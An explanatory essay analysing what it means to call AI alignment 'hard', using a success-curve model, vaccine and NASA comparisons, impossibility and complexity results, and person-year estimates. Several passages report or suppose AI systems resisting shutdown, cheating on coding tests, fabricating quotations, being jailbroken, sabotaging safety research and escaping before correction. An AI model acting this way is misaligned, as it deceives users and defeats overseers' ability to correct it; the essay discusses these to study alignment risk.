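# How hard is AI alignment, and relative to what? Difficulty measured against effort, time and coordination

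## What it means to call alignment difficult

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of text and other data, reward the outputs they like, and then test how it behaves. They do not write its goals by hand, so a system that passes the tests may have the goals they wanted, or it may have other goals that happen to produce good behaviour while people are watching and can correct it. These cases are hard to tell apart by testing behaviour alone.

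Most of the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People can retrain or switch off a chatbot that misbehaves. A superintelligence with goals of its own might anticipate being retrained or switched off and prevent it, in which case a mistake in its goals could be permanent.

Arguments that this ends in catastrophe usually take for granted that somebody will build superintelligence, and then rest on two further premises:

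- The technical premise: alignment is hard to achieve.
- The institutional premise: companies and governments will not respond well enough.

On most readings, the argument requires both that alignment is hard and that companies and governments respond badly. If alignment is easy, careless companies may get it right anyway. If it is hard but companies and governments respond well, they can wait or commit the resources it takes. The exception is a very strong technical premise, that no response would be good enough except never building the AI. Whether someone holds that premise depends on what they mean by "hard", and people mean quite different things by it.

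### Three meanings of "hard"

- Hard as a property of the problem. No realistic amount of work solves alignment, or the least amount that does is very large.
- Hard with the resources on offer. Success is unlikely with the people, time, access and cooperation that society is going to supply.
- Costly to apply. An aligned system takes much more money or time to build than an unaligned one of similar ability, or performs much worse. Researchers call this difference the alignment tax.

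Absolute difficulty is a property of the problem, so a speaker can assert it without saying what resources are available. Effort-relative difficulty depends on those resources, so a speaker can state it only as a chance of success with a given amount of work, time, access and coordination.

Alignment can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. If a training method takes 30,000 person-years to discover (a person-year is one person's full-time work for one year) but adds nothing to the cost of a model, its absolute difficulty is very high and the tax is zero. If everybody already knows a method that works, but it doubles the price of every model, developers in a race skip it because the tax is high. A problem that needs only 500 person-years is still hard relative to effort if fifty people have two years to solve it, since they can supply only 100.

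The practical advice differs too. Someone who thinks no realistic effort will succeed has reason to oppose building superintelligence at all, while someone who thinks the current effort is merely too small has reason to ask for more.

### The success curve

A little notation helps here. Write *S*(*x*) for the probability that people solve alignment by the time they need the solution, given that society supplies resources *x*. This function is the success curve. The resources have at least four components, so that *x* = (*w*, *t*, *a*, *c*):

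- *w* is work, in person-years.
- *t* is calendar time. Some of it is serial time, which extra people cannot shorten because each step waits for the one before.
- *a* is access to frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, since a method that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones.
- *c* is coordination between developers: how far they share safety findings and hold back together instead of racing.

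*S* is a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the arrival of superintelligence and count the successes. It is also relative to a fixed standard of success. If "solved" requires an AI whose values match ours exactly, *S* is lower at every *x* than if "solved" requires an AI that does useful work as instructed and does not try to seize control. Two people can argue about difficulty for a long time before they notice that they are using different standards.

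Presumably *S* does not fall as *x* grows, because nobody has to use the extra resources. Access may be an exception, since wider access to frontier models also helps people who want to build stronger ones sooner.

The level of supply is the *x* that society in fact provides. Call it *x*\*. It is one point, and the success curve has one value there, *S*(*x*\*). The different meanings of "hard" now look like this:

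- Absolute difficulty in its extreme form says that *S*(*x*) stays near zero for every *x* that anyone could realistically supply.
- Absolute difficulty in its milder form says that *S*(*x*) becomes high only when *x* is very large.
- Effort-relative difficulty says that *S*(*x*\*) is low.
- The alignment tax is not a value of *S* at all. It is a price that developers pay after somebody has found a solution, though a high price can make them less willing to coordinate on using it.

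Even the milder absolute claim is partly relative. Resources have four components, so no single "least amount" gives, say, a 90% chance. Many combinations do, some with more people and others with more years. A claim that alignment needs 100,000 person-years therefore assumes something about how many calendar years those people have and which models they can study, whether or not the speaker mentions it. Coordination complicates the claim further. An agreement between developers improves the odds in large part by lengthening *t* and widening *a*, so the inputs to a supposedly technical function depend partly on institutions.

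A single probability can hide large disagreements about how difficult alignment is. In a hypothetical case, two researchers both put the chance of success at 10%, given the effort, time and coordination they expect. One thinks fifteen more years would raise it to 80%, while the other thinks it would rise only to 12%. They therefore disagree about whether a slowdown is worthwhile, but asking each for a probability of catastrophe would not reveal this.

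A curve can also be flat because of ignorance. Someone evenly split between "current methods already suffice" and "nothing will ever work" should put the chance of success at 50% at every level of resources. That person is quite confident that more resources won't change the odds, despite being very unsure how hard alignment is.

### An example: vaccines

Vaccine development is a useful comparison because people have attempted it with very different amounts of effort, time and coordination. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) covers 605 candidate vaccines against infectious diseases that were in development between 1998 and 2009. The average candidate needed 10.71 years from the preclinical phase (laboratory and animal work) to registration and had a 6% chance of reaching the market. A disease with many candidates has better odds of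 getting a vaccine. *Accelerating vaccine trials* (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021) gives an average development time of five to ten years, while *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine* gives a typical range of 10 to 15 years, with mumps the fastest before COVID-19 at about five.

Chinese authorities shared the genome of the new coronavirus on 10, 11 or 12 January 2020 (accounts differ). Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine sequence on 13 January, and the first trial volunteer had received the vaccine by 16 March, 63 days later according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The Oxford vaccine reached its first volunteer 104 days after the genome's publication and its first patient outside a trial after 360 days, according to *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*. By the end of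 the year, at least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before they pay for the next, which is sensible when most candidates fail. In 2020, large public investments let them overlap the stages. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* describes how they began big final-phase trials and built commercial-scale factories before they had much confidence that the product would work. Governments accepted that some of this money would be spent on failures. Supply had been low before partly because vaccines earned thin margins. According to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, universities did much of the relevant research for that reason, which left many ideas unfunded at the proof-of-concept stage.

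The safety standards did not change, and developers submitted larger sets of efficacy data than they usually do. The vaccines also relied on earlier research that money could not buy in 2020. Scientists knew to target the virus's spike protein because they had studied two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that Moderna and the German firms BioNTech and CureVac had worked on mRNA, the technology behind several of the vaccines, for more than a decade. The Oxford team had refined its production process over several years and many batches. *Critical Path to First-in-Human Batches of ChAdOx Vectors, Including for Emergency Response* acknowledges that the team also had a good deal of luck. Its facility happened to have been making a similar product, and losing any one of a handful of experienced staff could have stopped the effort.

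COVID-19 vaccines were developed in under a year, counting from January 2020, but that figure is misleading about the resources, because the *x* included years of work that other people had already done. Even so, "a vaccine takes ten years" turned out to be largely a statement about the resources usually supplied, though many people had taken it as a fact about vaccines.

Vaccines can be slow for reasons other than a lack of funds. COVID-19 differs from the average disease in its biology as well as its budget, so comparing the two mixes a move along one curve with a switch to another. HIV shows how much the curve can differ between diseases. In Pronker and colleagues' data, HIV projects had run for 17 years through the final trial phase without an approved vaccine. They measured investment by the value of company mergers and acquisitions in each disease area. This is a crude proxy for research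 spending, but it came to about $91 billion for HIV and only $77 million for Japanese encephalitis, where more than one project in ten reached regulatory submission. They found no correlation between the money invested in a disease and the rate of success. A pessimist about HIV vaccines can therefore argue that the curve is low and nearly flat, at least over the range of spending tried so far.

### How others define difficulty

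Philosophers debate what difficulty is, mostly because they want to know what makes something an achievement. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a man with one arm tying his shoelaces, which is trivial for most people but an achievement for him because it is difficult for him. In her book *Achievement*, which gives her full account, Gwen Bradford equates difficulty with intense effort and argues that things are difficult only relative to someone. When people call climbing Everest difficult, they have a reference class in mind, usually human beings, and one can always imagine aliens who would find it easy. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains how the same view handles a violin virtuoso who plays a very demanding piece without strain. The piece is difficult relative to violinists in general but not for her.

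If Bradford is right, even "absolute" difficulty in the sense used here is relative to someone. It leaves out the resources, but it still means difficulty for human researchers, or perhaps for human researchers with AI assistants.

Hasko von Kriegstein thinks effort accounts for only one kind of difficulty. In *On Being Difficult* (2019), he imagines a dying boy who wants his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father's task takes far more effort, but the mother will probably fail at hers, even though it takes no more effort than she would exert anyway. Von Kriegstein calls the father's task hard and the mother's difficult. He explains the mother's kind of difficulty as a low probability of success for some common reference class, such as adults of average ability.

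Alignment could be difficult in either way. A programme may need a vast amount of tedious, reliable labour, like the bonfire, in which case more money would plainly help. It may instead be like the home runs, where people could fail however well they perform.

Von Kriegstein also considers a rich child who buys an expensive car. The average person could not do this, but it seems odd to call the purchase difficult. He suggests that outside endowments such as wealth reduce the difficulty of a task, whereas talents let a person do more difficult things. On this view, extra funding would make alignment easier, while a generation of better scientists would be able to solve it, though it would be no less difficult. The success curve does not require this distinction, because funding and talent both raise the chance of success, and one can count the scientists' talent in *w* by weighting their work.

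Von Kriegstein allows that a task can be too difficult to be possible. Dunkle (2025), in *Difficulty, effort, and ability*, suggests that only possible actions have a difficulty, so that "it is difficult to bend spoons with one's mind" is a misuse of the word. On that view, people who believe no amount of work could align a superintelligence should say that alignment is impossible, not that it is hard. Dunkle prefers to measure an action's difficulty by the least ability that makes success reliable. This has nearly the same form as the milder absolute claim about alignment, with ability in place of resources.

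Von Kriegstein (2017) complained in *Effort and Achievement* that writers on achievement were using substantially different notions of effort and so talking past each other. The alignment debate has the same problem with "difficulty", and the stakes are higher.

Engineers have met the question in a more practical form. At NASA, John Mankins wanted a measure of how hard a technology would be to develop, to go with the agency's existing scale of how mature it already was. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, proposed five levels:

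| Level | Expected difficulty | Chance of success with "normal" R&D effort | What Mankins advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very low | 99% | One short project |
| II | Moderate | 90% | One approach, begun early enough to try another |
| III | High | 80% | At least two approaches |
| IV | Very high | 50% | Several approaches, with time to change the whole system concept |
| V | Needs a fundamental breakthrough | 10–20% | Basic research before any system design |

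A later NASA document gives the top two figures as lower bounds, over 99% and over 90%.

The scale is explicitly relative to effort. Each level gives the chance of success with what Mankins calls a normal effort. He does not define "normal", though his colleagues at NASA presumably knew what he meant. His advice for the higher levels also implies that the chance improves with more than a normal effort. For example, if four approaches each had a 50% chance of success and failed independently, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one worked. Real approaches often share an assumption and fail together, so the true gain would be smaller.

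There is no agreed level of normal effort for alignment. Nobody has built a superintelligence before, and people who call the problem hard may be picturing today's research field, a crash programme, or the best that humanity could ever do. "Alignment is hard" can therefore describe either the whole curve of success against effort or one point on it. If it describes the curve, the institutional premise adds new information about where on the curve society will end up. If it describes a point, the speaker has already included a guess about how companies and governments will behave, and adding the institutional premise may count their failure twice.

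## Difficulty as a fixed property of the problem

If extra effort makes no difference to whether people solve alignment, someone can say how hard it is without guessing how much effort society will put in. Extra effort might make no difference because alignment is impossible, or because ordinary AI development would produce aligned systems anyway.

### Yampolskiy's argument that control is impossible

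Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they try to solve it. Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complains that nobody has done this for controlling superintelligence. He argues that humanity can't "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence.

His question is broader than alignment. An AI that looked after people well while making every decision itself would still fail his test, because people would no longer be in charge. He also picks the hardest kind of system, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, since anyone can check its source code, but he expects that we will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology advances.

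One of Yampolskiy's arguments uses a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" If the car obeys literally, it stops in the middle of the highway, while a car with some common sense pulls onto the shoulder. A car that guesses the passenger's intentions drives to the next rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a restroom. A car that acts on its own judgment of what is best for the passenger stops at a gym without waiting for an order. The more the AI decides, the less control the person has. But people who keep control can give contradictory or malicious orders, so Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety.

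This sets a very high bar for safety. Drivers sometimes crash ordinary cars, but we don't usually conclude that cars are uncontrollable. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Small risks do add up. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. But the risk need not stay constant. If it started at 1% a year and halved every year, the total over all time would be less than 2%. Whether people could reduce the risk that quickly presumably depends on how much work they put in. Even if perfect safety is impossible, the success curve for a slightly lower standard could have any shape.

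Yampolskiy also quotes another author's theorem that nobody can solve the "global" control problem of keeping every advanced AI under human control. One proof supposes that someone extracts the program of an AI proven safe, removes the safety features and distributes copies too widely to recall. The argument works only if someone does all that and nobody stops them, so a supposedly technical proof depends on an institutional premise about security and law enforcement.

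Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, who points out that an impossibility proof would have to cover every possible design and that a single counterexample would refute the claim. When Yudkowsky himself called the problem impossible, he meant "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy means it in the stronger, mathematical sense.

### What undecidability rules out

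A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. Their argument needs three programs:

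- An AI, *A*, turns an input *i* into an output *A*(*i*).
- A judge, *J*, returns 1 if an output is an acceptable response to an input and 0 if not. Every input has some acceptable output, and at least one input has an unacceptable output. *A* is aligned if *J*(*i*, *A*(*i*)) = 1 for every *i*.
- A verifier, *V*, reads the code of any AI, together with the judge, and always reports correctly whether the AI is aligned.

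No program *V* can correctly determine, from the code of any AI, whether that AI is aligned, meaning that it gives only acceptable outputs. If *V* existed, somebody could write an AI called *B* that runs a copy of *V* on *B*'s own code. *B* would give an unacceptable output to some input if *V* answered "aligned", and only acceptable outputs if *V* answered "misaligned". Either way, *V* would be wrong about *B*.

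The theorem concerns arbitrary programs. For the same reason, no program can decide whether an arbitrary piece of code sorts lists correctly, but programmers still write particular sorting programs and prove that they work. Melo and colleagues argue that AI developers could likewise start from components that they have proven safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof.

They also describe a filter that works on any AI that always halts. The filter runs the judge on each output and substitutes an acceptable default whenever the judge objects:

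*F*(*i*) = *A*(*i*) if *J*(*i*, *A*(*i*)) = 1, and otherwise a default output that *J* accepts.

*F* is aligned by the judge's standard, whatever *A* is like. It takes more compute to run and is less useful whenever the default replaces a good answer. These drawbacks are an alignment tax. AI agents, which act repeatedly in a loop, might never halt, so Melo and colleagues suggest forcing them to stop after a limited number of steps.

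All the difficulty is now in *J*, the program the filter needs to recognise acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues admit that writing it is the main practical obstacle. If *J* sees only one output at a time, a superintelligence could also carry out a harmful plan in steps that each look harmless.

Real computers have finite memory, so for them the question is decidable in principle. If an AI accepts inputs of *L* bits, a tester can run all 2ᴸ of them. Melo and colleagues use 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, which an input of ten characters already reaches at eight bits per character. Exhaustive testing is therefore limited by computing resources.

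Undecidability still matters to anyone who plans to train whatever model is cheapest and screen it for safety afterwards. Developers don't assemble today's models from proven components, and training doesn't favour programs that are easy to verify, so the theorem is a good reason not to expect one test to work on all of them. It doesn't settle whether developers could build a verifiable system instead, or how much that would cost.

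### The cost of reaching agreement

Complexity theory studies the minimum resources needed to solve a problem. Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) models alignment as a conversation between *N* agents, some human and some AI, about *M* objectives such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task, and *D* is the number of states. The agents start with different beliefs about which state the task is in and exchange messages. They succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

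Most of the assumptions make alignment easier. In the basic model the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, receive every message intact and face no adversary. Nayebi reasons that if alignment takes a lot of resources even here, it will take more in practice. His main results, ignoring constant factors, are below, where ν is the distance between the agents' starting beliefs.

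| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power, any method of communication | Some cases need at least *MN*² log(1/ε) bits |
| Unlimited computing power, agents who first build shared beliefs and update only gradually | Some cases need at least *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Unlimited computing power, Nayebi's own algorithm | Agreement always follows within *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
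| Limited computing power, agents who learn by sampling | Some cases need time that grows exponentially with *D* |

With a thousand objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the minimum in the first row is about 660,000 bits if the constant factor is one. That is 83 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a long magazine article. This is no obstacle, but it becomes one when the number of objectives, *M*, is astronomically large, for example if people want a separate objective for every state of a complicated environment. Nayebi therefore concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and he recommends agreeing on a short list.

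The results that depend on *D* are more worrying, because a realistic task can have an enormous number of states. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives an example with two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, where the estimated number of steps is a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros. That estimate comes from an upper bound for one protocol, so that many steps would be enough, but other methods might need far fewer. The exponential result in the last row of the table is a true minimum, but only for agents that use a particular kind of sampling, in a case constructed so that their beliefs differ over something too rare for random samples to reveal except very occasionally. Nayebi recommends concentrating testing on the states where failure would be dangerous.

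All of his minimums are for the worst case, so they show only that agreement is this hard for some objectives and starting beliefs. Human values may have a structure that makes agreement much easier. If so, the real problem would be easier than the model in this respect, though other things may make it harder. The model also ends when the agents agree, so an AI that agreed with people about what is good and then did something else would satisfy Nayebi's criterion, even though that is the main thing people fear from a superintelligence.

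Nayebi himself calls alignment "tractable in principle", and his results are about resources. His upper bound gives a point on a kind of success curve, because with that many messages the chance of agreement is at least 1 − δ. But the resources he counts are the bits and computing steps needed to carry out a known procedure, whereas society supplies alignment research with the person-years needed to find one.

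Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a similar claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common technique of rewarding a model for outputs that people rate highly. They argue that no such system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, resist manipulation and keep its data and computing needs manageable. Because the third requirement is a limit on resources, their argument leaves open whether a developer willing to spend much more could meet the other two.

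### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth thought there was about a 10% chance that simply giving deep learning more data and computing power would produce aligned AI. In late November 2025, another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, wrote in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that he was "fairly convinced" this was already happening.

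Garriga-Alonso argues that a prediction from the older story about AI risk has failed. More optimisation pressure was supposed to produce AIs with alien goals, but as developers have applied it, models have become better at doing what developers want. In an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, a model playing a stock trader bought shares after receiving an illegal insider tip and pressure from colleagues. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had correctly guessed what its bosses wanted, and notes that strong instructions for or against such behaviour pushed the rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0%. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, in which training a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and he knew of no case where that reasoning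 contained a plan to take over the world.

Commenters on the post disagreed about the facts. One said that models "lie to me every day", inventing quotations and disabling software tests to claim success. Another cited Anthropic's own report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when the prompt asked it to say if a task was infeasible. In a third example, a user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned PDF. It apparently couldn't read the file and made up passages that were just what the user was hoping for. Others replied that this was confusion rather than lying. The distinction matters because greater ability should reduce confusion but might make deception more effective. Garriga-Alonso later edited a footnote about insider trading to call it "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post".

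A deeper disagreement is about whether the behaviour of weaker models is evidence about superintelligence. One commenter compared seizing power to a good endgame in chess. A chess program starts aiming for good endgames only once it understands which ones are good. On this view, it is unsurprising that models too weak to take over don't plan to. The reply was that a chess program able to talk would talk about winning all the time, so people would know what it wanted. This is a reasonable answer if models keep writing down their reasoning honestly, but that is a strong assumption. The evidence in the post is from 2025, and more capable models have appeared since.

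Even if Garriga-Alonso is right about the models of 2025, it doesn't follow that effort hardly matters, because much of his evidence is of effort working. Cundy and Gleave's model lied less because they trained it to. Garriga-Alonso expects that developers use models to monitor cheating, and gives this as a reason there is less of it. He also cites research by FAR AI, a safety organisation, on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Larger models were not consistently harder to jailbreak without explicit safety training, but they learned more from each example when they were given it. He advises people to keep doing "all the obvious things" and thinks the present tools will probably be enough.

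He is therefore claiming that the chance of success is already high at the present level of supply and that more effort would add little. The curve could still fall steeply at lower levels. Showing that it is flat all the way down would require evidence from models that had received no safety work. It is also hard to decide what counts as safety work, since an assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product and developers fix it for commercial reasons. "By default" thus includes a prediction that companies will keep paying for such fixes, which they might not do in a rushed or less profitable industry.

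### When the curve is flat

Suppose that *S*(*x*), the chance of success with resources *x*, equals the same number *s* for every amount that society might supply. To get the overall chance of success, one averages *S*(*x*) over the possible amounts, weighting each by its probability *P*(*x*):

Σ *P*(*x*) *S*(*x*) = *s* Σ *P*(*x*) = *s*.

The probabilities add up to one, so the forecast of what society will do doesn't affect the answer. Two people who agree on *s* should give the same answer even if they disagree completely about what companies and governments will do. If *s* is near zero, alignment is hard both absolutely and relative to effort, and if *s* is near one, it is easy in both senses.

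Even if alignment were impossible, institutions would still decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that discovering that alignment is impossible could help, because nobody wants an unaligned AI and everyone would have a reason to agree not to build one. If alignment happened by default, people could still misuse aligned systems.

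Most people are not certain of either extreme. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that alignment is impossible and a 30% chance that it happens whatever anyone does. Their success curve then stays between 30% and 80%, and effort matters only for the remaining 50%. Wentworth's 2020 estimate, read as a claim that no special effort is needed, would put the bottom of the curve at 10%.

Whether a curve counts as flat also depends on the range of effort one considers. Suppose the chance of success stays near zero for the first thirty years of work and rises quickly after that. Someone who thinks society will never wait more than ten years will call alignment practically impossible, while someone who can imagine a fifty-year international pause will call it slow. They agree about the technical facts but disagree about how much effort is realistic. That disagreement would be irrelevant only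 if alignment were proven impossible at every amount of effort, or if it succeeded with no effort at all.

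## Difficulty as an amount of work: steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

There is a lot of room between "alignment happens by default" and "alignment is impossible". Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tried to mark it out in a diagram he posted on Twitter, which many people in the field now use. It has five marks, from easiest to hardest:

- Trivial
- Steam engine
- Apollo, the US programme that landed astronauts on the Moon
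- P versus NP, an unsolved problem about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check
- Impossible

The marks on the scale are famous projects, not quantities, so people read them in two ways. "Steam engine" might mean that alignment takes about as much work as steam engines did, or that alignment is the same kind of problem, one where engineers build something, watch it fail and fix it.

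The ambiguity caused an argument when Michael Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, claimed that humanity would probably still die in the steam engine case. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay took the scale to measure total effort and suggested "# person-hours" as a crude replacement for the axis. Another thought Olah meant that something like today's training and testing methods would work all the way up to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, also reads the marks as kinds of problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he puts alignment at the trivial or steam engine end if developers only have to train away easily detected bad behaviour, though he thinks it may well be Apollo-sized.

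### Counting the person-years

If the axis measures work, each project on it should have a number. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a long LessWrong post from early 2026 by a writer who calls himself Roger, tries to estimate how much work each project took and how much alignment has received so far. It then compares how far along each project was after the same amount of work.

Language models produced most of the numbers. Roger had Anthropic's Claude Opus estimate the historical projects, and he asked both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT about alignment. These are Fermi estimates, rough calculations from guessed quantities, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

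| Project | Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | People who worked mainly on safety, plus the science of thermodynamics |
| Rocketry, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All the work leading up to and including Apollo, without the separate Soviet programme |
| P versus NP, since about 1971 | 3,000–6,000 so far | Mathematicians, with a share of neighbouring work |
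| Alignment, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 so far | Safety and alignment research, plus some theory of how models learn |

Early steam engines worked fairly well, except that they often exploded and killed people. Roger could therefore separate the work of making them safe from the work of making them powerful. Discovering thermodynamics took only about 500 to 1,200 person-years, while boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000. The inspectors' figure is doubtful because the accompanying note multiplies 500 to 1,500 inspectors by 45 years, which gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. Unless there were far fewer inspectors for most of that time, the total for steam engine safety is too low.

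Roger couldn't separate safety from the rest of rocketry, so he counted all the work, about 97% of which NASA did between 1958 and 1972. The Apollo figure is more than a hundred times the figure for steam engine safety, partly because it covers a whole technology rather than only its safety work. The alignment figure covers only safety, so steam engines are the fairer comparison. An AI figure comparable to the rocketry one would also include everyone who has worked on making AI more capable.

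For alignment, the models started from Stephen McAleese's count of full-time safety researchers and scaled it up to include academics, independent researchers and people who work on safety part-time. Their scaling factors differed. Two of Claude's estimates were 4,500–12,000 and 5,300–8,700, while ChatGPT gave 9,000–23,000 and then 12,000–26,000. Roger found no clear reason for the gap and wondered whether one model was deliberately misreporting. He took the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates and added the work on learning theory to get a range of 3,600 to 27,000, with a geometric mean of about 10,000.

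### Where alignment stands on the scale

Roger argues that alignment can't be trivial, because it has taken 25 years and thousands of person-years and clearly isn't finished. To place it among the other marks, he looks at what engineers had achieved after a similar amount of work.

Work on steam engine safety had totalled 3,600 person-years by around 1870. Engineers had improved the safety valve, physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics, and boiler inspections had begun. Between 75% and 88% of the labour remained, but people could see roughly what it would involve. By 27,000 person-years, the work was complete or nearly so. Roger thinks alignment can only loosely be said to have reached even the 1870 stage, so he expects it to be harder than steam engine safety.

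Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years around 1945, when German V-2 missiles were falling on London, and 27,000 around 1954. That was four years before NASA's programmes started, and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. Roger thinks alignment is further along now than rocketry was in 1954. One of his reasons is that investors are betting heavily that companies can build human-level AI and control it, and nobody was making a comparable bet on rockets then. This seems like weak evidence, since investors may be betting that companies can build it without having thought much about whether they can control it.

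He concludes that alignment probably needs more work than steam engine safety and less than Apollo. His gut feeling is that the field is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious work that needs little new insight. If 10,000 person-years is 10% of the job, the whole job is 100,000. His full range for the work so far gives a total of 36,000 to 270,000 person-years.

The 10% comes from his survey of progress since 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. In February 2025, for example, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general. By June, several teams had published explanations of the effect and ways to reverse it.

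Some of the progress didn't come from alignment work. People used to worry that nobody could write human values down precisely enough to train a machine on them. Roger no longer counts this as a serious problem because language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, though he acknowledges that this doesn't settle whether a model cares about those values. He describes some of these changes as lucky breaks. The total work required therefore depends on the kind of AI that companies build, and it could rise again if they switched to a design that didn't learn from human text.

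### Why P versus NP breaks the scale

Opus estimated that mathematicians have put 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP since Stephen Cook framed the problem. They haven't solved it, but they have shown that three approaches can't work, which Roger counts as progress. He guesses that the whole problem will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. That is about as much work as making steam engines safe and roughly a hundredth of the work Apollo took, yet Olah's scale ranks P versus NP as harder than Apollo.

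An axis that measured only work would put P versus NP in the wrong place. The problem is hard because few people are able to work on it and nobody knows what a larger staff should do. The US government could speed up Apollo by hiring engineers and paying contractors, because the tasks were fairly clear. P versus NP may need an idea that nobody has had yet, and doubling the number of mathematicians would not double the chance that one of them has it next year. In von Kriegstein's terms, Apollo is more like the bonfire and P versus NP more like the home runs. An axis of person-years cannot include "Impossible", since no number of person-years would be enough.

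So up to Apollo the scale measures the amount of work, and after Apollo it measures how much the solution depends on a new way of thinking that money can't reliably buy. Someone who puts alignment at P versus NP may well agree with Roger about the person-years but disagree about whether they help.

Roger thinks that view is easier to hold if one believes that most current alignment work will be of no use for controlling superintelligence, and that the solution needs some abstract advance that few people, or none, are working on. He doubts both. Safety work in most fields consists of adding precautions, patching holes and analysing failures until the result is safe enough, and he expects alignment to resemble air or nuclear safety more than cryptography. He admits that an essential piece of theory might be missing, as if people were trying to make aircraft safe without aerodynamics.

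A common argument for the P versus NP view is that controlling something much smarter than people would need methods too clever for people to invent. Roger replies that he understands evolution gave him neurochemicals that attach him to his wife and child, and he is content to go along with it, so simple motives can work on a mind that fully understands them. But his example also supports the pessimists. Evolution selected for having many descendants, yet Roger says he once considered becoming a sperm donor to have more descendants and never got around to it. He acknowledges that developers would have to do better than evolution did, and that nobody has tested whether simple methods work on a superintelligence.

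### Finishing in time

An estimate of the total work doesn't show whether people will finish it in time. Roger assumes humanity has perhaps 5 to 20 years, and would like alignment done in about five.

According to McAleese, the field is growing by about 20% a year. After five more years at that rate, the number of researchers and the total work ever done would both be about 2.5 times as large. If alignment is 10% done now, it would then be 25% done, and if it is 20% done now, it would be 50% done.

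If the field grew by 50% a year instead, it would have about 7.6 times as many researchers after five years but would have done only about four times as much work in total, because most of the new people would arrive near the end. That much work would leave alignment 40% or 80% done. Roger concludes that the field is "very likely not" going to finish in time, and suggests growing it faster while also trying to gain more time. He expects AI to do some of the work but doesn't trust it to do the rest unsupervised, because a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to fix it.

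### A small problem that allows no second attempt

Even a modest amount of work might not get done in the right order. Dickens illustrates this with the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. Earlier steam machines were stationary and needed no brakes, and Cugnot didn't fit any to his vehicle. He allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine that they have to build such a vehicle in 1765, and that they will die if they build it wrong.

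He describes two ways that a steam-engine-sized alignment problem could kill everyone:

- A developer aligns a model that is almost dangerous and then builds a superintelligence with the same methods. The methods fail for reasons that a little tinkering would fix. But the superintelligence gets past the tests that caught its predecessor's faults, and it escapes before anyone can tinker.
- A developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work, because a competitor is close behind or because the chief executive wants power.

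The first case depends on what people in the field call the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system able to take over. After that, a mistake may not be correctable.

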